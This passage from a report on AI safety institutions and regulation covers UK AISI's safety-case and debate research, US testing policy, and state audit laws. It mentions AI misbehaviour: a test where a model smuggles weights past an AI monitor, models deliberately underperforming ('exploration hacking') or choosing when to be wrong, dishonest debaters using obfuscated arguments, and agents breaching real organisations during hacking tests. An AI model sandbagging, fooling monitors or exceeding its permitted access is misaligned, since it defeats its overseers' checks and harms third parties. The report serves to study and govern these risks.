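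Much of the agenda is about what models can do. The cyber team already had more than 80 automated tests. The autonomous systems team had written 50 tasks to find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting an AI monitor. To decide what to test, the team borrowed fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries, a method that starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

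The institute planned to use its findings to inform governments, help developers fix their models, and write standards and protocols. It also studies remedies, including alignment and "control", which means overseeing a system safely even if it is partly misaligned.

### Safety cases

UK AISI's alignment team started from the premise that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI", as the institute wrote in May 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team planned to write out the argument that a future system is safe, find the gaps in it, and recruit specialists to fill them.

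In engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system is safe. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not deceive its users", and supports it with smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Nobody can yet complete a safety case for a very capable AI system, so the institute's alignment team writes "sketches" that show where the gaps are. The team argues that without these sketches, researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that the argument depends on. A sketch also lets a mathematician work on one gap without mastering the rest of the field.

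The EU's Code of Practice requires a similar argument from companies. But a company seeking a regulator's acceptance wants its argument to look complete, while the institute's researchers want to find where it fails. Other industries have had this problem. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe.

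The team's first sketches are about honesty. A deceptive system can hide what its supervisors most need to know. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, and it could help with alignment research without sabotaging the work, though it could still be wrong.

### Supervising systems that outperform people

Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers. This method stops working once the judges can't tell whether an answer is right. Scalable oversight means finding ways to supervise systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. The institute's main approach to scalable oversight is debate, which its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, proposed in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

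In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose the question is whether a program of 10,000 lines contains a hidden way in for attackers. The judge cannot check the whole program, but one debater can point to a suspicious line, and the judge can check that. Training rewards the winner. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, the systems should learn to argue honestly.

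The institute's sketch divides the argument for debate into four claims that a developer would have to defend:

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to play the game well | A model deliberately holds back, so training never reinforces the better strategy ("exploration hacking") |
| Good play leads to correct answers | A debater wins with an argument too complex to refute, or exploits a predictable human mistake |
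| The system behaves similarly after release | Users ask questions unlike those in training |
| Being right most of the time is enough | The model chooses when to be wrong |

An argument too complex to refute is called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater breaks its case into a huge number of plausible steps, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack. For example, if the debaters split a claim in two and follow one half, and do this 20 times, the number of possible end points is:

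2²⁰ ≈ 1 million

The judge checks only one end point. If just one end point is false and the honest debater has to guess at every split, the chance of reaching it is about one in a million.

The team's proposed remedy is called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true, and the prover can challenge those estimates. The estimator doesn't have to find the false step, because it can put a little doubt on all of them. If an argument needs 100 independent steps to be true and each has a 99 per cent chance, the whole argument is probably wrong:

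0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

But if each step has a 99.9 per cent chance, the result is about 0.90, and the argument is probably right. The conclusion has reversed because of a difference too small for either system to estimate reliably. The method therefore works only for "stable" arguments, where small errors in the estimates don't change the answer much. The team does not yet know how often real arguments are stable enough.

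The claim about being right most of the time is also harder to defend than it looks. The team hopes to prove that training with enough data, time and computing power will produce an honest system. Such proofs usually allow a small error rate. A model that gives 10 million answers a day and is wrong once in 10,000 makes 1,000 errors a day. If the errors were random, many might be harmless, but a model with bad intentions could save them for the questions that matter most. One idea is to average many outputs so that no single answer is decisive, though the team says high-stakes uses need something more robust.

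The team also wants experiments, including one in which a red team trains bad goals into a model. Other researchers then apply an alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

The team posted its plan on the forum LessWrong, where one reader did not expect debate to work but thought that solving many of the smaller problems would be useful to other approaches. That assessment is fair, and it is a good reason to divide the work into smaller problems.

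### The Alignment Project

The team thought there were enough existing problems for ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment. To attract them, the institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the Canadian institute, Amazon and Anthropic among its partners. Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser joined the advisory board.

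Universities, companies, charities and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks from Misaligned AI Systems* lists cryptography, computational complexity and cognitive science among the priorities. UK AISI says successful applicants can also receive computing power and regular advice from its researchers.

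By 20 February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That day the government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded. Griffin describes the whole £27 million as already awarded, but the government gave that figure as the amount available.

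The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Two of the four Canadian researchers with grants, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, work on making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure, according to Amii (2026), their research institute in Alberta. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio sits on the advisory board, which is a conflict of interest if he had any say in that award.

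OpenAI's contribution creates a different conflict of interest, because the company supplies about a fifth of a fund led by the institute that tests its models. The sum is too small to give a company of OpenAI's size much leverage, and outside mathematicians have less reason than OpenAI's own staff to protect its products. The first grants date from 2026, so it is too early to judge the projects by their results.

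### What the institute reports about its own work

The institute summarised two years of testing in its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025. The report recorded rising scores, jailbreaks that took longer, and the first time a model completed a cyber task that requires up to ten years of experience. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

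The section on autonomy was fairly reassuring. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute had seen early signs of the relevant abilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, agents in the institute's own tests were attacking real targets on the internet. The December finding may have been correct for the models and settings of the time, but it poorly predicted how agents would behave the following summer.

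Another study from the institute, published in Science that December, found that training language models to be politically persuasive made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive but also systematically less accurate.

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute examined whether AI systems would become harder to oversee and what might weaken existing oversight methods. By 30 November, eighteen months of alignment research had not solved the problem the team started from, and the institute was warning the Prime Minister that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute called this view "highly uncertain".

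### Money and a new home in government

It is hard to tell how much of the institute's money supports this kind of research, because the institute has published no figure for the share it spends on research not tied to testing. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a republished New York Times article, puts total government backing at £360 million and the workforce at roughly 100. The workforce figure looks low, since the technology department counted more than 100 technical staff alone. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, nearly twice the institute's annual budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards but does not say how much each will get.

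In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. He also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, and later set up an AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs. The institute now has more direct access to decision-makers, but it may also find it harder to publish work that embarrasses them.

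In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### Should the institute have legal powers?

The Labour government had planned to give the institute a basis in law, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator that could impose sanctions. The committee objected that British regulators could neither test a model before release nor block it, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

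In November the Commons business committee similarly called for a regulator that could pause risky training, require independent checks and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply evidence, and the separate regulator would enforce the rules.

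The institute's voluntary access to models proved fragile that September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute could again test the latest models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

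A British law might not have prevented this. Anthropic had offered one of the withheld models, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations, so a duty to submit models for testing before their sale in Britain would not have applied to it. Parliament would have more influence over models sold in Britain, because developers want British customers. But a company given conflicting orders by the British and American governments might delay its British launch or cancel it.

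In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*, De Zoete says the institute gets its access through "trusted relationships" with developers. Developers have given it early versions of their models and models without their usual safeguards. If its findings could lead to a fine, company lawyers would have reason to limit what its testers see to the legal minimum. Research could suffer too, because a regulator has to treat companies consistently and defend its decisions in court. Staff who now look for new problems might spend their time repeating the same approved tests.

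However, OpenAI has called for mandatory safety rules and independent assessments. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that rich companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than their smaller rivals. Even so, a request for legislation from one of the main developers weakens the argument that it would destroy trust.

The business committee's separate regulator would spare the institute most of the enforcement work. Companies would still have reason to be guarded, though, because the regulator would rely on the institute's evidence. The two bodies would also compete for the same scarce specialists. Britain's air accident investigators offer an alternative. They have a legal right to demand evidence, but their job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and a different body regulates airlines. Parliament could give the institute a similar right to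 examine AI models without the power to punish anyone. That would secure access while protecting research better than making the institute a regulator, although another body would still need the power to act on a bad result.

Ministers have left open whether to legislate. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and proposed using an existing cyber security bill to look at reports of serious incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

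Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, has gone much further with a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban any AI system that could seriously damage British security by overriding human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and this one has none. If it passed, officials would need a way to recognise such a system before anyone built it, and the institute's researchers cannot yet provide one.

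## The US federal government in 2026: voluntary testing and White House control

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the US institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In February Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by effectively blacklisting the company.

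A director who used to work for a developer may have a conflict of interest when his staff test that developer's models. Britain accepted that risk when it recruited its institute's senior staff from the industry. Some American officials thought Burns was removed because of the feud with Anthropic, according to the Wall Street Journal article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished by Hindustan Times.

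His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the institute in the meantime. The institute still had no permanent head in November.

### The agreements of May 2026

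On 5 May, soon after Fall arrived, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's AI Action Plan and instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after their release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Some testing can take place in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

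All of this depends on the developers' consent. NIST hoped for "voluntary product improvements" and announced no penalty for a company that withholds a model or ignores a finding.

By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The public has seen very few of the results. Those made public include the two joint reports with the British institute in 2024 and, more recently, assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions. Anyone can download and retest those two Chinese models, but outsiders cannot check an evaluation of an unreleased American model this way.

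### Executive Order 14409

By late spring, models that could carry out cyber-attacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had disrupted Trump's hands-off policy. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an early draft of a new order would have required 90 days of testing. The White House scrapped that draft in May, and on 2 June Trump signed a milder one, Executive Order 14409.

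Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a voluntary review. It was to work roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model".
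2. Officials measure its hacking abilities with a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model.

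Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public launch. Press reports often describe them as a period before public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company that handed over a model for two days would still meet the terms.

The table compares the order with the reporting duty that Trump had revoked in January 2025.

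| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations, until Commerce set better conditions | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Dangers considered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; escape from human control | Cyber-attacks |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |

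Trump's order is more useful to testers, who would rather have a model than a report about one. A threshold based on ability is also closer to the danger than one based on computing power. But a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will cross a classified threshold. And a model that made it much easier to produce a biological weapon would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order relied on existing budgets. Agencies would also collect sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems, which could attract hackers.

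The drafters added that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But this limit applies only to section 3, and the government kept its other powers. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security and barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, this effectively took both models off the market. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks and said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

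OpenAI then worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model later that month. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had wondered whether agencies would use the voluntary review to impose "soft mandates". After what happened to Anthropic, agencies hardly needed to, because developers had good reason to cooperate whatever the order said about licences.

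### CAISI on the sidelines

Another law firm's analysis, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), mistakenly described the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. CAISI had announced its new testing agreements four weeks earlier. The mistake is understandable because the order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not name CAISI. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

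In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials also told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued testing internally. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies, and did not list CAISI among the participants.

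OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to have more money and responsibility. It had worked with the institute since 2024 and thought its testing was sophisticated. It may also have preferred to deal with a civilian agency that had no power over releases rather than with security officials who might want to delay them.

### The summer's incidents and the unpublished framework

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and by September it had reported a fourth case. The EU made its own inquiries. The voluntary review might not have prevented these accidents, because it covers models nearly ready for release and they happened while developers were testing.

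The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework for the review. The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The White House chose not to publish the framework. On 4 August officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that take part will see the details.

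Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who described it to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer restricts its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses the model. Officials from several agencies review the models, and they asked companies for versions as close as possible to the final one. That request is sensible, because testers of o1 in 2024 had struggled with an early version.

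The framework's weakest part is its exemption for models with public weights. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a test before release is most valuable for these models. The exemption does protect smaller developers and academics, who rely on open models and could not easily afford secure facilities and access logs.

In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework had still not been published. There was no sign of a release by early December.

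### The arguments over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published tests would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass them. Companies may be more willing to hand over a model without its safeguards if they know the results will stay confidential. Officials can also change an unpublished threshold as soon as it becomes outdated, whereas the EU kept its threshold of 10²⁵ operations long after its drawbacks were known.

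These arguments are much weaker when applied to the review procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing which companies should submit a model, how long the review takes or who makes the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Secrecy also favours companies that are already large. A start-up whose next model might be covered can't budget for a review without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement in August. A month later, a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

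It is also hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Within five months, the administration had blacklisted Anthropic, removed a former Anthropic employee from CAISI and restricted Anthropic's models. Each decision may have had a sound reason. But if the government later delays an Anthropic model under unpublished rules, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it acted for security reasons or out of hostility to the company.

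Other researchers also cannot learn from CAISI's methods when it does not publish them. Sayash Kapoor, a specialist in evaluating agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. A public agency with access to the best models could help develop one, but other testers can build on its work only if it publishes.

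### The accord of 29 September

After the summer's incidents, Trump invited technology executives to the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They agreed to meet regularly, establish safety standards and put four layers of checks in place:

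- **Internal controls:** the company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team:** its staff check that the monitoring works and fix any problems.
- **Outside auditors:** a third party independently assesses the controls.
- **A board committee:** independent directors read the audit reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

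Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators doubted whether the controls were clear or strict enough. The controls also don't seem to apply to the rest of the industry.

Biden had obtained similar promises from many of the same companies in July 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the new accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to let outside experts work inside their development teams and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. He doubts this is enough because, by the companies' own account, their existing safeguards had just failed. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told him that Biden's officials had known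 voluntary promises would not be enough, which was why Biden followed them with an executive order.

The companies have since agreed to deadlines. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement on a follow-up meeting on 3 December. If the quotation is accurate, each company will hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by the end of December, and will have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to notice a missed deadline, but they will find it harder to judge the standards because the companies write them.

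### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in communications and other documents that are not laws. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human abilities, the subject of Bostrom's book. The order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. A simple program that sorts job applications could therefore count as Super Intelligence. Officials had 60 days to draft a possible new definition.

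On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

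Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. This duty would be narrower than Biden's but better suited to the events of 2026, because it would cover accidents during testing. Democratic Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer criticised the Force. Trahan complained that it had no authority from Congress, and Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections.

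### Control of the institute moves to the White House

By mid-October, news organisations were calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably resulted from Trump's order on terminology, though the new name is known from press reports, not an official notice.

The reported move to the White House is less certain. On 12 October the news website The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the institute. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two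 unnamed former officials who described a looser arrangement, in which CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Cairncross then left (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, was due to run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed a successor (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office in interim capacity*, 2026). If the reporting line is still in place, some of the country's civilian AI testers now report partly to the head of its intelligence services.

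Supporters of the change think that closeness to Trump could bring the institute more attention and money, both of which it has been short of. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, also thinks the emphasis on national security pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but such evidence would be hard to obtain because CAISSI no longer publishes its assessments.

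### Whether this is compliance

The May agreements, the framework and the accord impose no duty, and a company may decline or withdraw, so they are not compliance in the strict sense. The accord still looks much like a compliance programme, because it uses the internal controls, outside auditor and board committee that companies use for their financial accounts. But financial auditors work to published standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for false accounts. AI auditors have no agreed standard, and under the accord they report to the company's own board. Clayton, a former SEC chair, has cited the agency's approach to risk management as a model.

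The accord might still have legal consequences. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. A company that publicly promises independent audits but doesn't carry them out could give the FTC evidence of deception. Because any penalty would be for breaking the promise, a company can reduce the risk by promising less.

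The June restrictions on Anthropic's models had far more force than the accord, but the government had published no threshold that Anthropic could have checked beforehand. A company can't comply with a rule it hasn't seen, so its safest course is to stay on good terms with the officials who might act against it. The claim that government turned safety into compliance therefore fits Biden's reporting duty much better than anything the federal government did in 2026. Enforceable duties in the US now come mainly from the states.

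### Proposals in Congress

Lutnick could rename and redirect the institute by announcement because no law fixes its purpose. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called on Congress to make it a permanent unit of NIST. Other proposals concern developers. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. A discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and the security testing of frontier models.

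The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and there was no sign by early December that Congress had passed any of these proposals. Obernolte's proposal is probably the easiest to pass, since it places no burden on companies and OpenAI also wants a stronger institute. It would prevent a future Commerce Secretary from abolishing the institute. To protect the institute's independence too, Congress would have to specify who appoints the director and when the institute may publish a result that the White House would prefer to withhold.

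## US state laws and private auditors

In August 2024, in the same week that NIST announced its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, California's legislature passed a bill to make safety work compulsory. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. A developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training, and be able to shut the model down completely
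- assess whether the model could help to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and not release it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

California's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for any later violation. For a model at the threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The duty to hold back a dangerous model went well beyond Biden's executive order, which only required companies to report.

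OpenAI, Google, Meta, several venture capital firms and some California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. They argued that it would drive developers away, discourage the release of open models and interfere in a national matter. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, although a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

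This is a fair criticism of a computing threshold, but it can't fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That law left out the vetoed bill's audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### Three laws on disclosure

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's supporters had dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

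| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| New models | Publish a report on release | Publish a report on release | Publish a report on release |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
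| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Enforcement | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The most important duty in SB 53 is to follow the framework. Before the law, a developer could publish a safety policy and ignore it. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own rules. But the company still writes those rules, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

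Illinois's law is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "a de facto national compliance standard" because developers are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state.

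### Two kinds of audit

Descriptions of the Illinois audit differ. The Illinois Senate Democrats announced that auditors would assess "compliance with the law". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a check on whether companies comply with their own standards. The two overlap because the law requires a company to follow its own framework, but an audit against the whole law could also find that the framework omits a required subject. Neither description clearly requires the auditor to decide whether the framework would prevent a disaster.

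Suppose a developer's framework requires extra security once a model can solve half of 50 expert-level hacking tasks. The developer allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the model solves 22 tasks, or 44 per cent. The developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

An auditor checking whether the company followed its framework would ask for the test records. She would confirm that staff ran all 50 tasks on the version that went on sale and that the right manager approved the release, so the company would pass.

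If the auditor's job is to decide whether the framework is good enough, she starts with the test. She repeats it with 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model solves 34 tasks, or 68 per cent. She also asks why the company set the limit at half, and whether its ordinary safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. She concludes that the company followed its framework but missed the danger because the framework was inadequate.

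The more demanding audit is more useful to the public but harder to do fairly. No state has defined how much risk is acceptable, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same framework, though they would probably agree on whether a manager signed a form. The easier audit, however, penalises developers for making ambitious commitments. A developer that raised its limit from 50 to 90 per cent would find its framework easier to follow and its audit easier to pass.

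### What California's statutes provide

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without joining a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* sets conditions for independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial or other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, although a reasonable fee is allowed.
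- It may not audit its own work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek a job with the client during the audit.

The auditor must report whether the client followed its internal safety standards, describe any deficiencies and disclose important gaps in the evidence. In the hacking example, she could report the small token allowance as a gap, but she and the client could agree on a scope that excludes the quality of the test. The statute requires her to give the report to the client, not to the public, whereas Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted version.

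The other law, SB 813, is closer to the more demanding audit. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to assess them. They may charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under the full statute, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

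Earlier drafts offered developers much more in return. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. Under a later draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813*, courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit done to an accepted standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Legislators were right to drop the immunity, which would have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient certifier. But developers now have less reason to volunteer for audits.

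The timing is also awkward, because Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open. California's frontier law still does not require audits.

### The case for private auditors

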